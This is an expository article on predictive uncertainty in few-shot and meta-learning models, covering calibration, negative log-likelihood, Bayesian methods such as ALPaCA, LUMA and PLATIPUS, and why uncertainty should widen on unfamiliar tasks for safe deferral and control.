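# Predictive uncertainty in few-shot learners: why it should grow on unfamiliar tasks, and how this is tested

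## Few-shot learners, predictive distributions and calibration

In few-shot learning, a branch of machine learning, models learn a new task from a handful of labelled examples. An ordinary image classifier may need thousands of pictures of each kind of object, while a few-shot learner gets perhaps five and also uses what it learned earlier from many related tasks. Researchers build these models for settings with little data about each case, such as a patient with a few past brain scans or a machine with a short recording of its vibrations.

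Five examples of a new task are often too few to determine the right answer. If a model still returns a single confident value, its user has no warning that the value may be wrong. Predictive uncertainty is how widely a learner spreads its predictions over the possible answers. The safety question is whether this spread grows on unfamiliar tasks, as it should.

### Learning from many tasks

The field's standard toy problem is fitting a curve. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the version that later work copies, along with a learning method called MAML. Each task consists of a sine wave with its own random amplitude (height) and phase (sideways shift), together with data from that wave. The learner sees five points on the wave and must predict the wave's value at other positions. The five points are the context set,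 which many papers call the support set, and each of the other positions is a query.

Meta-training means training on thousands of such tasks, using each task as ordinary training uses a single example. In each round, the training program draws a wave and gives the learner its five points. The learner adapts to these points, which in MAML takes one or a few small corrections to the network's weights. The program then measures the adapted learner's error at other points on the same wave and adjusts the starting weights so that adapting from them would give a smaller error. After enough rounds, the network has learned what the waves have in common, in particular their fixed wavelength, and needs the five points only to estimate amplitude and phase.

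*Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination* (2025) still uses this test. It draws amplitudes between 0.1 and 5 and phases between 0 and π, and scores each learner on 1,000 new curves. These come from the same distribution as the training curves, so they are familiar tasks even though the learner has not seen them. Five points from a parabola would be an unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), task.

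### One value or a spread of values

When MAML is trained on squared error, it predicts a single number for each query. A model can instead output a predictive distribution, which spreads probability over all possible answers. This distribution consists of five probabilities if the answer is one of five classes, and is often a bell curve if the answer is a number. The bell curve has a mean and a predictive variance, which measures its width.

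Rufolo, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *Variational meta-learning inference for low dimensional neural system identification*, compared a single-valued meta-learner with a probabilistic version of it. They meta-trained both on 1,000 slightly noisy sine waves and tested them on 100 new ones. The single-valued learner's error averaged 0.062 with five context points and 0.548 with one, almost nine times as much. It outputs a single curve in both cases, so a user cannot tell from the output which fit is good.

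The probabilistic version had errors of similar size (0.026 with five points, 0.634 with one), but it also produced a band of three standard deviations on either side of its curve. On the test wave that Rufolo and colleagues plot, the band is narrow with five points and wide with one. The wide band still rises and falls like a wave, as it should, because one point leaves the amplitude and phase undetermined but meta-training has already fixed the wavelength.

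### Scoring a distribution

A single-number prediction can be scored by its difference from the true value, but a predictive distribution needs another kind of score. The usual choice is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the actual outcome. Lower values are better, and many learners are also trained to minimise the NLL. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) treat each patient as a task. A random part of the patient's history serves as context, and training minimises the NLL of the recorded disease stages.

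Because of the logarithm, NLL penalizes confident errors heavily. Suppose a learner choosing between two classes raises its confidence from 90% to 99%. Its NLL falls by about 0.1 if it is right and rises by 2.3 if it is wrong, so the extra confidence lowers its average NLL only if it is right more than 96% of the time.

For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score for a true value y is

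NLL = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalizes the predicted width σ, and the second penalizes error relative to that width. If the learner predicts 2 and the true value is 3, the NLL is 1.4 with σ = 1, 2.1 with an overly cautious σ = 3, and 48.6 with σ = 0.1. Squared-error training amounts to holding σ fixed, so it doesn't train the learner to adjust the width.

The NLL is also a proper score, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true distribution. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, list this among its merits but add that it lacks robustness. For example, one miss like the 48.6 above can largely determine the average, even among a hundred good predictions.

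### Noise and missing knowledge

A wide prediction can have two causes. Noise uncertainty, called aleatoric uncertainty in the literature, arises when the measurements scatter around the curve, and more examples of the same kind will not narrow the prediction below that scatter. Knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, arises when the context set does not determine which curve is right, and more examples would help.

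The law of total variance separates them. Write f for a candidate function that could have produced the context set, and y for the value at the query:

Var(y) = E[Var(y|f)] + Var(E[y|f])

The first term averages the noise variance around each candidate function. The second measures how much the candidates' predictions vary. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with formalising this use of the law for models with hidden variables.

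Suppose two functions fit the five points equally well. At the query, one predicts 2 and the other 6, each with noise variance 1.

- The average noise variance is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.
- The mean prediction is 4, each function lies 2 away from it, and the variance between them is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4.
- The total is 1 + 4 = 5, a standard deviation of about 2.2.

A sixth example that rules out one function reduces the variance from 5 to 1, and further examples never reduce it below 1.

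The arithmetic is exact, but *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that variance summarizes a distribution only crudely. In the worked example, the true predictive distribution has two peaks, at 2 and 6, with a dip between them. A normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 5 has the correct variance but peaks in the dip, where its density is more than three times the true value. A learner trained on squared error would predict 4, which neither function predicts.

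The split also requires access to the candidate functions. Many networks output only the final predictive distribution, and *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats the missing candidates as a problem in its own right. Even when a model reports both an aleatoric and an epistemic term, those names can be misleading. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) studies networks trained to predict the energies of atomic structures from noise-free labels. The networks still learn a nonzero "noise" variance, because it includes whatever variation the model fails to explain. The paper therefore uses aleatoric and epistemic as working labels for two computed quantities, which seems appropriate.

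### Calibration and sharpness

In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues call a forecasting method calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen with relative frequency p. For numerical forecasts, this means, among other things, that 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the predictions are. It can be checked from the forecasts alone, whereas checking calibration also requires the outcomes.

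A predictor can be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a few-shot learner given five new and equally common image classes would be calibrated if it ignored the context set and assigned 20% to each class for every picture.

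The 2007 paper quantifies this with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a hidden mean from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution around that hidden mean, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees the hidden mean. A "climatological" forecaster ignores it and always states the base rate, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. By the law of total variance, the noise contributes 1 to this variance and not knowing the hidden mean contributes the other 1.

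| | Ideal forecaster | Base-rate forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 50% interval | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Outcomes inside the 90% interval | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Average width of the 90% interval | 3.29 | 4.65 |
| Average NLL | 1.41 | 1.75 |

The two have nearly the same coverage but differ in their widths and NLL. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest predictions that are still calibrated. The NLL is useful partly because it rewards both sharpness and calibration, while other calibration scores measure only calibration.

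Calibration is also relative to a population of cases. For example, a learner that answered every sine query with the spread of all its training curves at the queried position would be calibrated on new sine curves, but we would have no reason to expect it to be calibrated on parabolas.

### When the prediction should widen

Four situations call for a wider prediction:

- the query lies far from the context examples;
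- the context examples are too few, or fit several functions;
- the whole task is unlike those of meta-training;
- the data are noisy.

Hoffmann and Klein consider medical forecasts made long after the available data, such as a prediction in 2025 for a patient whose scans date from 2005 to 2008. They prove that a common type of single-estimate learner puts nearly all its probability on one disease stage as the time gap grows. On simulated disease histories, a Bayesian version that averages over many possible settings of the network's last layer was less overconfident and better calibrated.

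The right amount of uncertainty depends on more than distance from the context points, though. Finn and colleagues found that when all the context points lie in one half of the range, MAML can still trace the sine wave through the other half. It can do so because every wave in meta-training had the same wavelength. A rule that widened every prediction with distance would be too cautious there.

*Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Finn, Xu and Levine, 2018) addresses ambiguous tasks with PLATIPUS, a version of MAML that samples many possible solutions to a task. In one test on photographs of faces, the positive examples share three attributes but the concept to learn consists of only two of them, so three concepts fit the examples equally well. MAML covered only one of these concepts each time, while PLATIPUS covered 1.94 on average, with slightly lower accuracy (87.8% against 89.0%)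 and a better NLL (0.56 against 0.73). More photographs with the same three attributes would not have resolved the ambiguity, so the number of examples is a poor guide to this kind of uncertainty.

A few-shot learner can have a low median error on unfamiliar tasks and still fail badly on a few of them. *Meta-LSQ* (2026) reports on a learner that was meta-trained only on sine curves and then tested on S-shaped ones. Its median error was about 40 times smaller than that of a MAML network, but its mean error was far larger because, on a few tasks, the fitted curve took extreme values wherever there were no context points. A user would most want a wide predictive interval on those tasks.

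A model needs a noise term that varies with the input if some measurements are noisier than others. The experiments in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) use one fixed noise variance for all inputs, so every change in the predicted width comes from the knowledge term. A model set up that way cannot widen its predictions where the measurements are noisier, even if it widens them correctly far from the training data.

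A learner can meet one of these demands and fail another. The method of Rufolo and colleagues widens its uncertainty band when it has only one context point. But it places a single bell curve around the best-fitting solution, and they warn that it may understate the uncertainty when a quite different solution fits just as well.

Park, Almecija and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, give the clearest figures. They gave several learners five context points from familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and measured how often each learner's uncertainty score was higher for an unfamiliar task than for a familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5. After meta-training on sine curves, deep kernel transfer, which bases its uncertainty on how far a query lies from the context examples in a learned feature space, scored only 0.25. A conditional neural process, a network that compresses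 the context set into one summary before predicting, scored 0.999. When Park and colleagues added straight lines to the meta-training and left only quadratic curves as unfamiliar tasks, the neural process fell to 0.51. Its predictions on the familiar sines and lines were still far more accurate than MAML's, with a squared error of 0.14 against 0.53.

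## Why uncertainty should grow on unfamiliar tasks

For safety, a few-shot learner should be less confident on unfamiliar tasks. People will eventually give it tasks unlike those in its meta-training, where its error rate tends to rise. A person or program has to decide whether to act on each answer, and to do so needs a probability that matches how often the learner is right. If the learner's confidence stays the same while its error rate rises, users will act on answers they should have checked.

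*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, gives examples from machine learning in general. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its errors. A medical classifier may be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the case for a doctor. A system that manages a power grid may confidently detect a shortage that doesn't exist and overload the grid. In each case, lower confidence would give someone a reason to check.

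In the agenda's scenario, a model has plenty of labelled data during training and little or none after deployment, when the data may come from a different distribution. The goal is a model that often performs well on the new data and "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can take conservative actions or ask a person. A few-shot learner is in a slightly better position because each new task comes with a few labelled examples. Five points from a parabola, for instance, will usually fit none of the sine waves in meta-training, which is evidence that the task is unfamiliar.

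A model's confidence can also become wrong while it still ranks cases well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast classifiers such as spam and content filters, describes a general pattern in which calibration degrades faster than accuracy as the data change. It supports this with a worked example, which is thin evidence for a general rule, but the mechanism is simple. Suppose half of all posts are unsafe, and 80% of the posts that a filter scores at 0.8 are unsafe. If the share of unsafe posts drops to 10% and nothing else changes, the filter still ranks posts in the same order, but only 31% of those it scores at 0.8 are unsafe. Any program that uses the score to decide which posts need a closer look will then decide badly.

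### When acting pays

Suppose a correct action is worth 1, a wrong action costs 20, and deferring to a person costs 1. If the learner's answer is right with probability p, acting on it is worth on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 20 = 21p − 20

Deferring is worth −1, so acting is better only if 21p − 20 > −1, which means p > 19/21, or about 0.905.

Suppose the learner is right 60% of the time on a set of unfamiliar tasks. If it gives its answers a probability of 0.99, the user expects to gain 0.79 per case and acts, but loses 7.4 per case on average. If it gives them a probability of 0.6, the user defers and loses 1 per case. Giving 0.6 instead of 0.99 therefore reduces the average loss by 6.4 per case, even though the learner is no more accurate.

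Underconfidence does less harm in this example. If the learner is right 99% of the time but states 0.6, the user defers and loses 1 instead of gaining 0.79, a difference of 1.79. The stakes also determine whether overconfidence matters. If a wrong action lost only 2, acting would be better than deferring whenever the learner's probability of being right exceeded one third, so the user should act whether the learner stated 0.6 or 0.99.

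Calibration on average is not enough, because a learner can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose 95% of tasks are familiar and the learner is right on 99% of them, but it is right on only 60% of the unfamiliar ones. It is right 97% of the time overall, so it is calibrated on average if it states 0.97 for every answer. Its user then always acts on the answers and gains 0.38 per case. A learner with the same accuracy that states 0.99 on familiar tasks and 0.6 on unfamiliar ones is also calibrated, but its user defers on the unfamiliar tasks and gains 0.70 per case.

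### Deferring and asking for more examples

The simplest use of a wide predictive distribution is to defer the decision. Finn and colleagues say that in few-shot classification of medical images, uncertainty is crucial for deciding whether to trust the classifier.

They add that uncertainty can help predict whether more data would improve the result. If the solutions their method samples disagree about a query, another labelled example may rule some of them out, but it will help little if the uncertainty comes from noise.

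Asking for another label can lose less than deferring. In the payoff example, suppose one more label reduces the payoff by 0.5 and raises the learner's accuracy from 60% to 95%. Getting the label and then acting loses 0.55 per case on average, compared with 1 for deferring.

A system that acts in the world can also collect the missing information itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that a robot could move closer to a speaker it cannot hear well, or try a potentially dangerous chemical reaction in a controlled environment first.

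### Cautious control

A moving robot often has no time to consult a person, so engineers use the predictive variance to limit what it attempts. In an example from *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), a drone plans conservatively while its dynamics are still highly uncertain, and its path gets closer to the optimal one as the uncertainty shrinks.

Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, applied this idea to a meta-learned model. Their robot floats like a small spacecraft and must carry cargo past obstacles without knowing the cargo's mass, inertia or centre of mass. Each payload is a task. Meta-training covers simulated payloads that bring the total mass to between 25 and 60 kg, and during operation the robot updates only the last layer of the network. It then repeats these steps:

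1. It computes a set of parameter values that contains the true ones with high probability.
2. It simulates a planned movement for many values from this set, which shows where the robot might end up.
3. If it finds a route to the goal on which all these simulated paths avoid the obstacles and respect the speed limits, it takes that route.
4. Otherwise it makes a small exploratory movement that ends in a region known to be safe, and starts again with the new data.

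In 250 simulated problems, the robot reached the goal without breaking any constraint 93.2% of the time, against a target of at least 90%. Lew and colleagues also tested a planner that used the same meta-learned features but treated the average parameter values as correct, and it succeeded 19.6% of the time. On a physical robot of about 16 kg, the full method made three exploratory movements before heading for the goal. The first used almost no thrust and was for estimating the tilt of the table. The comparison planner hit obstacles.

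These payloads came from the range used in meta-training, so the tasks were familiar but started with too little data. The proof of safety also assumes the model's initial uncertainty is calibrated for that range. If the payload brought the total mass to 80 kg, the task would be unfamiliar and the proof would not cover it.

### Safe optimisation and intervals that are too narrow

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings for a machine in few trials. It fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and uses the model's predictions to choose the next trial. In the safe version, some quantity such as vibration must stay below a limit, and the algorithm tries a setting x only if

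μ(x) + βσ(x) < 0

Here μ is the predicted vibration relative to the limit, σ is its standard deviation, and β sets how cautious the rule is.

Suppose μ = −1, β = 2 and the correct σ is 0.8. The left side is 0.6, so the algorithm rejects the setting. If the model gives σ = 0.3 instead, the left side is −0.4 and the machine runs the setting. Under the model, the chance that the vibration exceeds the limit is about 0.04%, but the real chance is about 11%.

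The usual model is a Gaussian process, which calculates σ from the distance to earlier measurements and an assumption about how smooth the unknown function is. If the function is less smooth than assumed, the uncertainty intervals at points between measurements are too narrow. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites safety violations from 2019 that had this kind of cause. It adds that many teams fix such assumptions in advance, although it is not always clear how to choose them for an unknown function.

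The choice of the multiplier β is also a problem. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) examined SafeOpt, a popular family of safe algorithms, in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. As far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the theoretically justified β with a rule of thumb, usually 2, which removes the safety guarantee. In their simulations, the true function fell outside the intervals even in fairly easy settings.

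Repeated trials make a violation more likely. With β = 2, even a correct bell curve has 2.3% of its probability above the interval. If each of 100 trials carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one violation would be 90%. The true figure would be lower because most real trials are further from the limit and their errors are correlated. A safe method still needs bounds that hold for all trials together.

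Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, learn the model's assumptions from earlier tasks. They first search for the smoothness and variance settings that give the narrowest intervals that stay calibrated on the earlier data. They then meta-train the Gaussian process with F-PACOH, introduced in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*. F-PACOH steers predictions towards high knowledge uncertainty where meta-training data are scarce.

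Rothfuss and colleagues tested their algorithm on a high-precision robot that inspects semiconductor wafers. The algorithm tunes three controller settings to reduce the position error while keeping potentially damaging vibrations below a limit. Each task is a different step size, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres, and meta-training used 20 tasks with 400 measurements each. On new tasks, the method found good settings faster than safe optimisers without meta-learning, and it never exceeded the limit in simulation or on the real robot. They also tried a grid of smoothness and variance settings, and every combination that passed their calibration check ran without a violation.

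This is good evidence that calibration matters for safety when the new tasks resemble the old ones. But the check uses only data from earlier tasks, and Rothfuss and colleagues warn that their method may not ensure safety on tasks that differ systematically from those.

Other researchers rely less on the model's own intervals. *Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning* (2023) recommends choosing β to reach the desired safety probability instead of trusting a meta-learned model's uncalibrated intervals. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026) use conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors on past cases. This lets them keep violations at or below a rate the user chooses, for example when a new treatment must not do worse than standard care. Standard conformal prediction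 assumes that new cases resemble past ones, so it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar tasks either.

Fiedler and colleagues replace σ in the safety rule with a known limit on how fast the function can change. If vibration at a tested setting is 1 below the allowed maximum and can rise by at most 2 per unit of adjustment, every setting within half a unit is safe, minus an allowance for measurement noise. This protects the machine even if the learned model is badly wrong, as long as the engineers know the true limit on the rate of change.

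### The concern in AI safety writing

The 2016 agenda treated recognising unfamiliar data as a safety problem in its own right, and called the question of how a system should respond "mostly unexplored". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for agents, included distributional shift among its problems. Its wording is narrower, covering how an agent can behave robustly in a changed environment but not whether it recognises the change.

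Language models drew more attention to the idea of abstaining. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) discusses robustness to distributional shift as one of the qualities that make a system safe to use, and recommends that a language model stay conservative or decline to answer when it is uncertain. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) goes further, arguing that learning should start from what the data do not show. It proposes second-order measures, which express uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

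*Positive Alignment* (2026) calls the representation of uncertainty safety-critical as AI systems become more persuasive, because people come to treat a system that always appears certain as an authority.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed recent proposal. It proposes training a predictor whose probabilities approximate what a given body of evidence supports, and using it as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if the system stays silent. If the log-odds of harm are higher for releasing the answer by more than a set margin, the system withholds it and can switch to a safe fallback. This is the defer-or-act rule with a learned probability of harm, so the guardrail would fail if the predictor assigned a very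 low probability of harm to an unfamiliar action that was in fact harmful.

Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. Their proof does not cover harm that results from mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation. Errors on unfamiliar tasks mostly have these causes, so the proof leaves the few-shot problem open.

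### Objections

Wide predictions can be useless. A learner that predicted 0.5 for every answer would never cause the loss of 20 in the payoff example, but its user would lose 1 on every case, including the easy ones. The same problem occurs in robotics. Lew and colleagues considered safety methods based on a limit on how fast the dynamics can change, and concluded that their robot would never classify the goal as reachable with these methods. Fiedler and colleagues had good results with a limit of this type, but they were tuning a few settings. Lew's robot plans many steps ahead, so worst-case errors add up along the route. A learner should therefore make the narrowest predictions that are still calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, which is harder than just making wide ones.

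A wider predictive distribution helps only if someone uses it. The planner that succeeded 19.6% of the time had the same meta-learned features as the full method, but it usually failed because it ignored the uncertainty in its parameters. Deferral also needs a safe fallback, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that there may be no time to ask a person. A calibrated probability is still useful in that case. If deferring carried a penalty of 15 instead of 1, acting would be the better choice whenever the probability of success exceeded 0.24, so the user of the learner that is right 60% of the time should act and prepare for failures.

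People may start to ignore frequent alarms. If a reviewer approved half of the deferred cases without looking, the average loss on the unfamiliar tasks would rise from 1 to 4.2 per case. The 2016 agenda notes a related problem, that exploring agents may act too often or too fast for people to judge each action. It argues that the agent must therefore distinguish risky actions from safe ones, which also requires good uncertainty estimates. Designers can also account for the reviewer's limited attention by assigning a higher loss to deferral. Raising this loss from 1 to 3 lowers the threshold for acting from 0.905 to 0.81, so fewer cases reach the reviewer, though the number of false alarms still depends on how well the learner recognises unfamiliar tasks.

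The strongest objection is that developers might gain more from broader training than from better uncertainty estimates. *Meta-learning for sample-efficient Bayesian optimisation of fed-batch processes* (2026) tested a meta-learned model on production processes far outside its meta-training. The model still found good recipes in a few experiments, probably because it had learned how the variables generally affect one another. So errors don't always rise steeply on unfamiliar tasks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* likewise reports that training on many kinds of data helped speech recognisers cope with new kinds.

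But higher accuracy makes up for overconfidence only if it is high enough. If broader training raised accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks from 60% to 85% while the learner still stated 0.99 confidence, its user would lose 2.15 per case, which is worse than deferring every time. Broader training can also make the remaining unfamiliar tasks harder to recognise. In Park and colleagues' comparison, this happened to the conditional neural process, a competing method, once meta-training included straight lines as well as sine curves.

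The robot experiments suggest that a planner needs both accurate predictions and uncertainty estimates. Lew and colleagues also tested a version that kept the cautious planning and a calibrated starting uncertainty but replaced the meta-learned features with random ones, which predicted the robot's motion less accurately. This version succeeded 59.6% of the time, well above the rate for the planner that ignored parameter uncertainty but well below the rate for the full method.

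## How few-shot learners compute their uncertainty

Few-shot learners get their predictive variance in three main ways. Some apply exact Bayesian formulas to features that a neural network has learned. Some adapt several copies of a network to the new task and measure how much their predictions differ. Others use a single network trained to take the context set as input and output a predictive distribution directly.

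Few-shot learners compute their uncertainty by approximating Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that might describe a new task. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the functions that fit the context set, and the reweighted distribution is the posterior. Averaging the functions' predictions with these weights gives the posterior predictive distribution. In few-shot learning the prior comes from meta-training, so a learner trained only on sine waves starts a new task with a prior over sine waves.

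### An example with one weight

Suppose every task has the form y = θφ(x) + noise, where φ(x) is a known feature of the input and θ is a weight that differs from task to task. Across tasks, θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. The context set for a new task is a single point with φ = 1 and y = 1.

The calculation is easiest with precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior has precision 1 and the context point adds φ²/0.25 = 4, for a total of 5. The posterior variance of θ is therefore 1/5 = 0.2. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean, 0, and the value of θ that fits the point exactly, 1, weighted by precision: (1 × 0 + 4 × 1)/5 = 0.8.

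For a query with feature φ, the predictive variance is

0.2φ² + 0.25

The first term is knowledge uncertainty and the second is noise. The variance is 0.45 at φ = 1 and 2.05 at φ = 3, where any error in θ has three times the effect on the prediction. Four more context points at φ = 1 would lower these variances to 0.30 and 0.68. Without any context points, they would be 1.25 and 9.25.

The posterior variance doesn't depend on the label y. If the context point's label had been 10 instead of 1, the posterior mean would be 8, but the variance would still be 0.2. A label of 10 is almost nine standard deviations from the prior's prediction, which is strong evidence of an unfamiliar task, yet the predictions are no wider than for y = 1. The label's NLL under the prior does depend on y, and rises from 1.4 for y = 1 to 41 for y = 10.

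### Bayesian regression on learned features

Harrison, Sharma and Pavone (2018), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression*, apply this calculation to a neural network. Their method, ALPaCA, replaces the single feature φ with the many outputs of the network's last hidden layer, and treats the weights of the final layer as the unknown θ. Its prior consists of a mean K₀ for these weights and a matrix Λ₀ that holds their precisions, measured relative to the noise. If Φ contains the features of the context points and Y their labels, the posterior has

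Λ = ΦᵀΦ + Λ₀

K = Λ⁻¹(ΦᵀY + Λ₀K₀)

and the prediction at a query x has mean Kᵀφ(x) and variance

σ²(1 + φ(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x))

where σ² is the noise variance. In the one-weight example Λ₀ is 0.25 and Λ is 1.25. At φ = 3 the last formula gives 0.25 × (1 + 9/1.25) = 2.05, as before.

Meta-training chooses the features and the prior together, by repeating four steps:

1. Pick a training task and a random number of its points to serve as the context set.
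2. Compute the posterior with the formulas above.
3. Score the resulting predictions on the task's other points by their NLL.
4. Adjust the network, K₀ and Λ₀ to lower that score.

Because the number of context points varies, the learner must produce suitable variances after one point as well as after ten. The score also depends on predictions made after the Bayesian update, so training favours features that work well with that update. Harrison and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a second network in the ordinary way and adding the Bayesian last layer afterwards. On sine curves, both networks' predictions had smaller variances as context points were added, but the second network's predictions were wrong.

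The learned features also determine which inputs count as close. On sine curves, one context point lowers ALPaCA's variance at points half a wavelength away, a whole wavelength away, and so on. A Gaussian process with a standard smoothness assumption becomes more certain only near the context point.

ALPaCA needs little computation. The computation for each new context point grows with the square of the number of features, and the total grows linearly with the amount of data, rather than with its cube as in a standard Gaussian process. In return, ALPaCA assumes normally distributed noise of known variance and treats every weight below the last layer as certain. Its output is always a single bell curve. Harrison and colleagues suggest this may be why it improved more slowly on recordings of people changing lanes in a driving simulation than on simulated robots. In those recordings, a car's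 next movement often has two likely values, one for driving straight on and one for switching lanes.

#### Extending the method to every layer

Park and colleagues extend the idea from the last layer to the whole network. Their method, LUMA, relies on the fact that a small change to a network's weights changes its output almost linearly:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + J(x)(θ − θ₀)

J(x) lists how much the output at x changes per unit of change in each weight. LUMA treats the network as a Bayesian linear regression, with these sensitivities as the features and the corrections θ − θ₀ as the unknown weights. Meta-training learns the reference weights θ₀ along with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the corrections. If only the last layer varies, the linear formula is exact and LUMA reduces to ALPaCA, apart from a constant term.

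The prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs is k(x, x′) = J(x)ΣJ(x′)ᵀ. For a context set with inputs X, the knowledge uncertainty at a query x is

k(x, x) − k(x, X)[k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹k(X, x)

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is the part that the context set removes. In the one-weight example at φ = 3, this gives 9 − 3 × 3/1.25 = 1.8, and adding the noise variance of 0.25 gives 2.05 again.

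The covariance matrix Σ is impractical for large networks, since it has a trillion entries when the network has a million weights. LUMA therefore lets the corrections vary in only a few directions and learns one variance for each. For the sine-curve network, which has 1,761 weights, Park and colleagues use ten directions. They choose these with the Fisher information matrix, which shows how strongly changes to the weights affect predictions across the training tasks. Because the sensitivities J change quickly early in training, LUMA keeps Σ fixed at the identity matrix for the first half of meta-training. It then computes the ten directions and learns their variances in the second half.

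Park and colleagues compared the Fisher directions with two simpler choices. Random directions worked well for sine curves but did worse than MAML when a deep network estimated the orientation of objects in images. Keeping Σ at the identity matrix worked for the images, but on sine curves the learned prior lacked some basic structure, such as the negative correlation between values half a wavelength apart. The Fisher directions did well on both problems.

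A single Gaussian prior also fits poorly if the training tasks fall into distinct groups, such as sine waves and straight lines. For this case, LUMA learns a separate prior for each group, with shared features. Given a new context set, it selects the prior under which the labels are most probable and updates only that prior.

This shortcut leaves out uncertainty about the group. In the earlier example of two equally good functions that predict 2 and 6, the correct variance was 5. If the functions belonged to different groups, LUMA would select one group and give a variance of 1.

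#### Scoring the context set as a whole

Since LUMA has an explicit prior over functions, it can calculate how surprising an entire context set is before adapting to it. The score is the joint NLL of the context labels under the prior:

½[(Y − m)ᵀC⁻¹(Y − m) + ln det C + n ln 2π]

Here n is the number of labels, m contains the prior's predicted means, and C = k(X, X) + σ²I is their joint covariance.

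The joint calculation can detect a conflict between labels that each look normal on their own. Suppose the one-weight example has two context points, both with φ = 1. The labels 1 and −1 are equally plausible individually, and each lies within one standard deviation of the prior mean. But both labels are noisy measurements of the same θ, and the noise is too small to explain a difference of 2. The joint NLL is 5.6 for the labels 1 and −1, compared with 2.0 for the labels 1 and 1.

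Unlike the predictive variance, this score depends on the labels. LUMA gives its user a variance for each query and a separate score for the task. A high score means that the prior behind the variances probably doesn't apply to the task.

The computation needed to train LUMA grows linearly with the number of weights, as it does for MAML. To adapt to a new task, LUMA must invert a matrix with one row per context label, which is trivial for five labels. The formulas require normally distributed noise, so LUMA handles numerical predictions but not classification.

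### Adapting several copies of a network

The small corrections that MAML makes to a network's weights are steps of gradient descent, each in the direction that lowers the loss on the context set. With L for the NLL and α for the size of the step, one step is

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ, context set)

Meta-training looks for the starting weights θ that give the lowest average L(θ′, queries).

In the one-weight example, suppose MAML starts at the prior mean, θ = 0. The gradient there is −4, so a step of size 0.2 moves the weight to 0.8, which is the posterior mean. A step of size 0.1 would move it to 0.4, which would be the posterior mean if the prior variance were one sixth instead of 1. The step size and the number of steps therefore act as a prior. Finn and colleagues note that this equivalence is exact for linear models with normal noise and approximate for neural networks. But MAML still ends with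 a single set of weights, so it provides no variance.

#### PLATIPUS

PLATIPUS, the probabilistic version of MAML introduced earlier, replaces the single set of starting weights with a distribution. For a new task, it works as follows:

1. Start from the learned average of the starting weights and take a gradient step on the context set.
2. Add random noise to the result, using a learned noise variance for each weight.
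3. Adapt from there by gradient descent, as in MAML.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to obtain more adapted models.

Each adapted model is a candidate function, and the variance between the models' predictions is the knowledge uncertainty. Unlike ALPaCA, PLATIPUS can represent two quite different explanations of the same data, because some starting points may lead to one and some to the other.

Meta-training has to learn how much noise to add, and it does so using the query labels, which are available for training tasks but not for new ones. It draws starting weights from a second distribution, whose average has moved towards weights that fit the queries, then adapts them to the context set and measures their loss on the queries. It also adds a penalty for the gap between this distribution and the one that uses only the context set. The penalty pushes the context-only distribution to cover starting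 weights that would have suited the queries. Finn and colleagues found that a heavier penalty gave more varied models but modestly reduced accuracy.

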